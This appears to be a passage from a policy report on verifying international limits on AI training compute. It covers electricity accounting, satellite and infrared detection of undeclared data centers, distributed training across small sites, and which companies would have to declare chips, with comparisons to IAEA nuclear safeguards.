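Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of a facility meter had a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute observation, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Combining a whole day's observations reduced the rate to 0.1 percent per day. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 500 sites would have about 180 false alarms to investigate each year, or roughly one every two days, which seems manageable for an international agency.

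The only false-alarm rates from real hardware in this line of research come from a probe on one H200. Kimpson found that his monitor wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of five-second recordings while the chip was generating answers and 0.1 percent while it was idle. Results from one chip are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a building with 60,000. None of these tests measured how often an honest data center would fail power accounting. Measuring that would take months of records from real sites, with inspectors who knew what was inside.

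The simulated detector also needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Billing meters typically record a total every 15 minutes to an hour, and a large training run may complete hundreds or thousands of steps in that time. Existing meters can therefore support an energy balance, but inspectors would have to install faster ones to look for training.

### Electricity that no utility sells

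The balance fails if some of the electricity bypasses the meter, which can easily happen at a large site even when no one intends to hide anything. To get power quickly for its Colossus 2 data center, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi to get approval sooner. A Memphis utility's sales records would not include the turbines' electricity.

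Outsiders had trouble even counting the turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator confirmed 46 temporary turbines, while Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026. xAI may have added some between the two counts. In the earlier example, a single 16 MW turbine would power about 9,500 chips. Also in May, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, asked for an emergency injunction to shut the turbines down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

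Inspectors with access to the site could put meters on the generators' output cables. Without access, they could ask the gas supplier for its records and estimate the electricity from those, but less accurately. A gas turbine turns roughly a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, and the share depends on the model, the load and the air temperature. Inspectors who assumed 35 percent when the turbines achieved 37 would underestimate the electricity by about 5 percent, which at a 100 MW site is enough to power about 3,000 chips.

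A government could also hide its power supply by generating electricity covertly. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, and concludes that covert generation on a substantial scale may be possible. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation and misses off-grid generation. The heat still has to leave the building, so measuring the cooling water would reveal power that the electricity meter had missed. Inspectors can take this measurement only at sites they can enter, but infrared images may show heat from other sites.

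Batteries distort monthly electricity totals less than minute-by-minute readings. A battery that charges at night and discharges by day returns most of the energy, so it changes the monthly total only through its losses. If a tenth of the site's electricity passed through batteries that lost 15 percent of it, the loss would be 1.5 percent of the total, equivalent to about 900 chips. Over shorter periods, batteries can smooth out the rises and falls used to detect training. Operators have a legitimate reason to use them this way, because large swings in demand can disturb the grid.

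### One meter for a whole campus

Utilities place meters where they need them for billing, which may be at the edge of a campus. At Horinger, only two of the three building zones have cooling that suggests AI work. If one meter served all three, its reading could not show how much electricity went to accelerators. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use the chips at Colossus 2. Even a perfect energy balance for that site would not show how much computing each company had done.

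Nuclear inspectors solve the same kind of problem by dividing a plant into smaller material balance areas. In a data center, this would mean putting meters on each building, then on each row of servers. Measuring at the servers would also remove the overhead factor, which changes with the seasons. If the factor were 1.15 in January and 1.25 in July, the same 100 MW measured at the gate would imply 62,000 chips in winter and 57,000 in summer.

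Many operators already have such meters, but they own the meters and control the software that reads them, so the readings are just another declaration by the operator. The utility's meter is better evidence because the utility and the operator have opposing interests as seller and buyer. It is weaker evidence when the same government backs both. The Chinese state owns the country's two largest grid companies. In Memphis, the city owns the utility, which has long bought its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

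A state-owned utility that understated its sales to a secret data center would have to hide the difference elsewhere in its accounts, just as two nuclear plants that agreed on a false shipment would leave one of them short of material. The difference would be easy to hide in national totals. China uses more than 1,100 gigawatts on average, so a 100 MW site is less than 0.01% of the total, far below ordinary losses in the wires. Inspectors could detect it more easily by comparing the electricity entering and leaving one substation, where 100 MW might be a large share of the load. They would need their own meters on the substation's cables, and a government might consider detailed grid data too sensitive to share.

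### What governments already collect

The European Union has the nearest thing to a declaration of data-center energy. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, or about 360 chips in the earlier example, to report each year by 15 May. The Additional Protocol has the same deadline.

Operators report total electricity use and the part that goes to IT equipment, so anyone with both figures can calculate the overhead factor. They also report water use, reused heat and renewable energy. The rules exist to improve efficiency, so they do not require a list of accelerators. They also exempt data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. The public sees aggregate figures, while the results for individual sites stay confidential. A yearly total would also do little to reveal a short training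 run, because the 72 gigawatt-hours in the example are about 8 percent of what a 100 MW site can use in a year, and a few months of low use could offset them.

American electricity statistics come mainly from suppliers rather than users. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, asks utilities how much electricity they sell to broad classes of customers, such as homes, businesses and factories. Its annual survey of generators covers grid-connected plants of at least 1 MW, so it can miss turbines that supply only a data center.

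In early 2024, the EIA used an emergency procedure to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use to it directly. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. The survey met this opposition even though a domestic agency ran it and no foreign inspectors were involved.

The available totals for data-center electricity use are useful for planning power plants but much too coarse for verification. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centers had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of all electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. Brookings cites a higher forecast of 1,065 terawatt-hours from the consulting firm Deloitte. An error of 1 percent in the 2024 figure would equal the electricity needed to run about 280,000 of the example's chips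 all year.

Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers in the United States will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of the country's electricity. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put AI's share of American electricity at still only a few percent, although data centers' power requirements had been roughly doubling every year.

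Some of these totals also cannot serve as an independent check on a chip ledger, because they are calculated from chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and everything else.

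## Finding what nobody declared

Meters, chip counts and power probes are useful only where inspectors know there is something to measure. A secret data center would not appear in any of those records, just as Iraq's secret conversion plant did not appear in its uranium accounts. Dust analysis is one of the IAEA's most useful tools for finding undeclared plants.

### What uranium and plutonium leave behind

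Enrichment and reprocessing plants release tiny particles even when well run. An inspector wipes a wall, floor or tool with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium and plutonium. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for the laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235 and tell whether somebody enriched the material.

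Inspectors can also estimate when plutonium was separated from spent fuel. Separation removes the americium, and new americium then builds up as plutonium-241 decays, so the ratio of the two gives a rough date. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's samples from Yongbyon pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and North Korea refused the further inspections that might have explained the difference.

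In Iran, inspectors had to know where to take samples, and they combined the samples with other kinds of information. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of keeping a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, and satellite images showed people clearing the site. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, although Iran had declared no nuclear material there. At Varamin they found uranium particles in 2020, about 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings. In May 2025 the IAEA assessed that both sites, and a third at Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency also complained that Iran had made inspections harder by cleaning up sites.

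### What a data center looks like from above

Computing leaves no such particles, so inspectors would have to look for the data center itself. The cooling equipment is usually the most visible part, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes it as hard to hide at large sites. Analysts can count the cooling units in satellite images, and even the fans on each unit, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

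Smaller sites need less unusual equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

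The only detection rates Koopmanschap and Barten cite come from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are a small sample, and a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

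Finding a data center in a large country is also harder than recognizing one in an image. Epoch AI's public catalog covers sites with only about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, though Epoch AI searches only for large sites. According to its *Methodology*, the search starts from news, satellite images and earlier research, then uses permits and company disclosures to fill in the details. A government hiding a data center would try to keep it out of the news and not publish its permits.

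Satellite images are better at checking declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centers in Ajman and Memphis with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI.

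Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, and they estimate an upper limit of around a million chips unaccounted for. More chips than that could be hidden, because knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location. A government could secretly take over chips from a company known to have bought them.

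### Heat, power lines and staff

Infrared satellites might find a data center by its steady temperature, since the chips run day and night. How well this works depends on where the heat goes. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed that draws 150 to 200 MW. The warming of the water is roughly

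temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × width of cluster × depth of mixing × speed of current)

If a 200 MW cluster is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes to a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the rise in water temperature to about 0.3 degrees Celsius. That is within the sea's natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometers, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

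Teague and colleagues find that such a site would be much easier to notice during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cables it would need. They think a mine or an ordinary industrial building is a more likely hiding place, because trucks can deliver the equipment and technicians can come and go without attracting attention.

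A 10 MW site on land needs a large grid connection, unless it generates its own power, and its demand hardly varies between day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least that size worldwide, and American cryptocurrency miners alone run 137 sites with similarly steady demand. A 100 kW site would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

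Purchases also leave a trace, because a large cluster needs network switches, optical cables, transformers and chillers as well as chips. One reference design for 8,192 GPUs has 292 switches. Suppliers could report their deliveries, much as states report exports of nuclear equipment. But ordinary cloud companies buy the same goods, so deliveries would be suspicious only if they exceeded what declared sites could use.

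A large site also needs staff, who could reveal it. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate, a run would stop about every half hour. Some failures need a technician to reseat a connector or replace a part.

Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work, which need little new technology. If each of the n employees on a secret project independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent for a staff of 20, 63 percent for 100, and over 99 percent for 500. But a government can lower p for all employees at once by threatening their families or telling them that the work is legal. Iraq's secret nuclear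 program employed thousands of people, and inspectors learned its full extent only after a war.

Network traffic may reveal very little about a single site, because its operator can bring in the training data on disks and carry the finished weights out on a drive.

### When the computing is over

Most of these traces exist only while someone is building or running the site. Under the assumptions used for earlier examples, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. The operator can then copy the weights, wipe the disks and switch off the power. Inspectors who arrive a month later may find undeclared chips, whose presence would itself be a violation, but they will not be able to tell from the chips what was computed. If the operator has also removed the chips, inspectors will find only the building and its large power supply.

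Archived satellite images could still show when the cooling equipment appeared, and utility records could show how much power the site used. These would be evidence of a data center, but not of a particular training run. Inspectors at Varamin could still find uranium after the buildings had gone, whereas an AI inspectorate would usually have to arrive during the run. It would therefore need quick warning and a right to enter undeclared places at short notice.

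### Training spread over many sites

A secret project can also avoid having a large site at all. In ordinary training the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and are usually close together. Newer methods, many based on one called DiLoCo, let groups of chips work separately for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for a number of steps.
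3. It calculates how its weights have changed, compresses the changes and sends them to the other sites.
4. Every site averages the changes, updates its copy and starts again.

Developers have legitimate reasons to distribute training, such as using chips in several data centers or coping with equipment failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this from teams at Google DeepMind and Google Research.

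*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public training run over the internet, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could take part, but the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 chips. Every 30 steps, participants exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold. At four bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update would have been 288 gigabytes, so the compressed one was about 2 gigabytes. Eight B200s would need roughly ten minutes for 30 steps, so each participant would have uploaded about 25 megabits per second on average. Each also had to download the others' updates.

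The MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, a thousand times that upload rate. It also covers any machines that work on the same job, whatever their connection, but inspectors would have to discover that the machines were working together.

The table compares the compute used for training runs over the internet with Epoch AI's estimates for models trained in data centers. For the internet runs, compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens.

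| Run | Connection | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.13 times |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.6 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Data center | About 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |
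| GPT-5 (2025) | Data center | Not public | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Data center | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 times |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, though Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not fully controlled because the data and training recipes differed. Training runs over the public internet are therefore far behind the frontier. Even so, Covenant-72B used almost 50 times the compute at which the MIRI draft requires prior approval, and about half the amount at which the draft bans training.

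The individual sites can be very small. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate GPUs, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. Larger models are harder to train this way. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a group of chips with 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. To train anything larger, the evader must split the model itself between sites, which usually requires much more communication.

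This is why the MIRI draft now limits memory as well as computing speed. About 50 older A100s match the computing speed of 16 H100s but have far more memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and multiplies the number of sites needed by five, to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. An evader could disguise the traffic between sites, but an inspection of one site might still lead to the rest.

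That is persuasive for a frontier-scale run, although the estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. It is less persuasive for runs near the draft's limit. Sixteen H100s take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so five such clusters could do it in one year if splitting the work between them lost no efficiency. If splitting the work made training five times less efficient, 25 clusters could still do it in a year. A project of that size would need only a few trusted technicians.

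A government could also take a middle course and use 20 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents each. Each site would draw about 5 MW, below the size that Clymer's program could recognize. Together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, or in 58 days at half the efficiency. If the compression in Covenant-72B also worked for a model with a trillion parameters, each update would be about 27 gigabytes. Each site would have to download about 520 gigabytes from the other 19, which would take seven minutes over a 10-gigabit line. Bandwidth would be sufficient, but nobody has publicly shown that the method works at that scale. The government would also have to obtain 100,000 chips and keep 20 buildings secret.

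An agreement that required declarations only from large data centers could miss a large training run spread across smaller sites. Lowering the size threshold would cover more sites, but many of the added ones would be the hardest to find. Declarations would have to cover who owns the chips and which sites work together, as well as the buildings. A good chip ledger would help more than a longer list of data centers, because a dispersed project needs at least as many chips as one at a single site.

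### How much uncertainty to accept

No search can prove that a country has no hidden chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this problem with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to inspect the other's territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.

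Inspections also gave each side opportunities to spy. Daley expects the same conflict over AI, where giving one side more assurance may expose more of the other's secrets. If the parties limit inspections to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of an agreement can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections.

Nuclear safeguards also allow for some uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about 90 percent for detecting a significant diversion, and infers a 10 percent chance of missing undeclared enrichment. That inference is doubtful, because inspectors can calculate the chance of missing an empty drum in a known store, but they can't do so for a plant that nobody suspects, or for a hidden data center.

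Negotiators can at least ask what a hidden cluster could do. The table assumes all the cluster's chips work together efficiently. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Prospects of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Poor, because it looks like an ordinary business |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Poor from satellite images alone |
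| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Good if nobody is hiding it, uncertain otherwise |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Better, because it is difficult to conceal |

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence. At the optimistic end of its 80 percent range, the group estimates that an agreement could keep unmonitored compute down to 0.1 percent of the world's total. In today's terms, that is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. If one government held all of them, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days.

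Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but keep developing AI. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be a modest threat to such a deal. It would need 289 days for a run that Colossus 2 could finish in two, so its owner would be unlikely to surprise a rival that was still training larger models. Under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cluster could break the limit in three days, while countries that obeyed stayed below it. A party to a ban would have reason to worry about even 1,000 chips, which it would be much less likely to find than the larger cluster.

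The parties could also leave out whatever they cannot verify, and limit only training that needs a very large number of chips. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty did something similar when they left out underground explosions and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect. The United States went on testing underground until 1992.

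## Who would have to declare

Even an agreement that covered only the largest training runs would need a declarant, somebody to report them. In nuclear safeguards, the declarant is a government. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 144 of which also had Additional Protocols. The Agency deals with a single national or regional authority for each state. About half of the states, 99, have a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for those with little or no nuclear material to declare.

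An AI agreement could also require governments to make the declarations, but they would have to get most of the information from private companies. Several companies may each know only part of what happens in one data center.

### Governments and licensed operators

Nuclear safeguards already cover many small holders. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 places. Slightly more than half of these places are facilities such as reactors and fuel plants. The rest are "locations outside facilities", such as hospitals, universities and factories that keep small amounts of nuclear material.

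Many large operators are state bodies. EDF runs all of France's power reactors, and the French government has fully owned it since 2023. Russia's state corporation Rosatom runs all of Russia's. In the United States and Japan, most operators are utility companies that need a license from the national regulator. An American reactor license runs for up to 40 years at first, and the regulator can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. French licenses have no fixed end, but the operator has to pass a safety review every ten years.

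Nuclear operators do go bankrupt and change owners. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned three nuclear power plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy in 2018. It emerged in 2020 as Energy Harbor, and the power company Vistra bought it in 2024. The reactors and their fuel stayed in place. American law forbids the transfer of a reactor license without the regulator's written consent, so the regulator knew at each stage who was responsible.

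A failed operator also leaves its nuclear material behind. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards on material end only when it is used up, too diluted to use or practically irrecoverable, or when another state takes responsibility for it. If the company disappears, the government must still account to the IAEA for the fuel. A new operator would find it hard to start work unnoticed, because it needs a license, a specialized building and fuel from a supplier that keeps its own records. Iraq avoided these checks only by building a secret, government-backed program.

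Governments do not always make good declarations. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in only 75 states. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with an older version of the small quantities protocol that suspends their duty to send an initial report on nuclear material.

### Who owns the chips

A government that had to declare its country's AI chips would first have to find out who owns them. American companies can buy these chips in the United States without a license, so no federal register lists the owners.

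Five American companies, often called hyperscalers, own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so the largest owners are easy to name. At the end of 2025, Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

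Epoch AI considers neoclouds the most important category of owner after the hyperscalers. These are newer, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave, which had 850 MW of active data-center capacity, enough for about half a million H100s at the rate in the earlier electricity example. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and there are "at least dozens more". Other owners include national laboratories and businesses that want to keep their data on their own machines. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments support to serve national interests, accounted for around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them.

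Universities would also have to declare if the threshold were low enough. The Carnegie Classification puts 187 American universities in its top research category, and each would need only three eight-chip H100 servers to exceed the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft.

Some owners keep their chips in colocation centers, buildings where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling and each customer brings its own machines. Equinix and Digital Realty, the two best-known landlords, each run more than 200 data centers. A building may hold equipment from dozens of owners, and the landlord may know how much power each owner uses but not which chips are in the racks.

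The number of declarants depends mostly on the size of the smallest owner the agreement tries to cover. The table is based on a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, about the level at the end of 2025. It shows how many owners besides the five hyperscalers would have to report if all those other owners were the same size.

| H100-equivalents held by each additional owner | Additional owners needed to cover 90% of compute | Additional owners needed to cover all compute |
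|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 8 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 76 | 116 |
| 5,000 | 760 | 1,160 |
| 16 | 237,500 | 362,500 |

Real owners differ greatly in size, so the true number lies between the extremes. With about 1,160 additional owners, an inspectorate would have roughly as many declarants as the IAEA has places to inspect, although many owners would have chips at several sites.

Counting sites gives a similar result. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public catalog covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*, up from about 15 percent originally. If the uncataloged sites were on average a tenth as large as the cataloged ones, there would be about 1,100 of them.

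### The companies that use them

The companies that train the best-known models often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column also draws on Epoch AI's ownership research.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Main owners of the hardware |
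|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceXAI, in some cases with outside investors |

The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. A declaration that gave only Google's total would not show that division.

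Companies also rent chips to rent them out again. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. Google rents capacity to Meta and is itself a customer of SpaceX. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 chips and rents them to a larger cloud company, which rents them to a model developer. If all three report 10,000 chips as their capacity, a careless inspectorate will count 30,000. It could avoid the overcount by asking for chip identifiers and recording each chip's owner, operator and user. A nuclear operator does not need this distinction, because a drum of uranium can be in only one material balance area at a time.

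### One data center, several companies

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how the information is divided among companies. Under arrangements made in 2024 and 2025, the energy company Lancium provided the land and grid connection, and the developer Crusoe built the data center. A joint venture between Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, financed the buildings. Oracle leased them, filled them with Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to OpenAI.

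The table shows which company would be the best source for each part of a declaration.

| Declared fact | Company that should know it first-hand |
|---|---|
| Site boundary and grid connection | Lancium |
| Building plans, cooling and power supply | Crusoe |
| Owners of and lenders to the buildings | The joint venture |
| Number, type and identifiers of the chips | Oracle |
| Chip-hours supplied to the customer | Oracle, with OpenAI's bills as a check |
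| Models trained and compute used for each | OpenAI |
| Customers who use the finished models | OpenAI and companies that resell access |

None of these companies could fill in the whole declaration from its own records. Oracle can count the chips, but it may not know whether OpenAI used them to train one large model or hundreds of small ones. Only OpenAI could work out the total size of a training run that also used chips from Microsoft or CoreWeave. The operator of a fuel plant, by contrast, can usually account for all the uranium in the plant.

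The chips may also belong to a separate company that exists only to finance them. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported plans for a $20 billion investment vehicle that would buy Nvidia processors and lease them to xAI for Colossus 2. If an agreement made the legal owner the declarant, a fund with a few administrators could have to report what happened inside one of the world's largest data centers, even though the operator would be a better source.

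This division of knowledge does let inspectors compare companies' records. If Oracle billed OpenAI for 50 million chip-hours and OpenAI reported using only 30 million, one of them would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could make fewer such comparisons at a company such as Google, which designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models.

### Owners that change between reports

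The Additional Protocol's annual reports are frequent enough for a reactor, because an operator may run the same building under one license for 40 years.

Chips would appear in far fewer declarations. Epoch AI estimates that they last three to six years, so a data center could replace its chips between seven and thirteen times during one such license. Data center owners disagree about how long the equipment will remain useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

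The total also grows too fast for an annual report. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a typical owner's stock would grow by 56 percent between 31 December, the date its declaration covers, and the protocol's deadline of 15 May. Just before the next declaration arrived, the owner would have five times as much capacity as its latest report showed. Even at the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would have 3.5 times as much.

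Monthly reports of purchases, sales and scrapped chips would solve most of this problem. Nuclear operators already report changes in stock that often. Some chips would still be in transit between declarants, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running in a data center, so the assemblers would have to report too.

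The companies also merge and split. xAI combined with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. The operator of the Colossus data centers therefore changed parent companies twice in less than a year. In November 2026 Nvidia, already the largest chip seller, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

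Mergers can also remove a useful comparison between a landlord's power records and its tenant's chip records, because both would then come from one company. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency miner that had begun hosting CoreWeave's AI chips in its buildings, for about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October, so the two companies remained separate.

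Chips used as loan collateral can change owners suddenly. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024 with its chips as collateral, and in July 2025 it raised another $2.6 billion for equipment to serve OpenAI. If such a borrower defaults, its lenders may take the chips and sell them to several buyers. The lenders would have to report both the seizure and the sales. Otherwise, the last declaration would name a company that no longer had the chips and perhaps no longer existed.

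Lenders that accept chips as collateral have good reason to keep their own lists of them, since a bank that cannot identify its collateral may not recover its money. Inspectors could compare a lender's list with the borrower's declaration, and an owner that wanted to hide chips would struggle to borrow against them.

Nvidia has $102 billion in cloud and data-center lease commitments, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). These financial ties to its customers make Nvidia's records a less independent check on theirs. The company has also become more selective about which neoclouds it supports, which Tunguz thinks could slow the growth of smaller ones. If any of them failed, their chips would need new owners.

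### Chips in one country and users in another

A company can use chips in another country without shipping anything. For example, a Chinese developer could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents 1,000 accelerators in Malaysia from a Japanese cloud company. If each state declared only the chips on its territory, Malaysia would report all 1,000 and China none. Both declarations would be correct and complete, but the inspectorate would not learn that a Chinese company was using the chips.

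INFCIRC/153 covers nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". An AI agreement could use similar wording, but the parties would have to decide who controls a rented chip. The Japanese company can switch it off, the subsidiary chooses the program, and the parent in China may receive the trained model.

For years, American export law treated buying advanced chips and renting them differently. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send such chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). But renting was largely free of such controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, according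 to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

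The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Under the assumptions in the earlier examples, that many chips would need 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

Several features of the rule would be useful in an international declaration:

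- It looks through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent, so the Singapore company in the example would count as Chinese.
- It adds up capacity at linked data centers, which share resources and workloads as one system.
- It covers later changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original export.
- It covers existing services, whose providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

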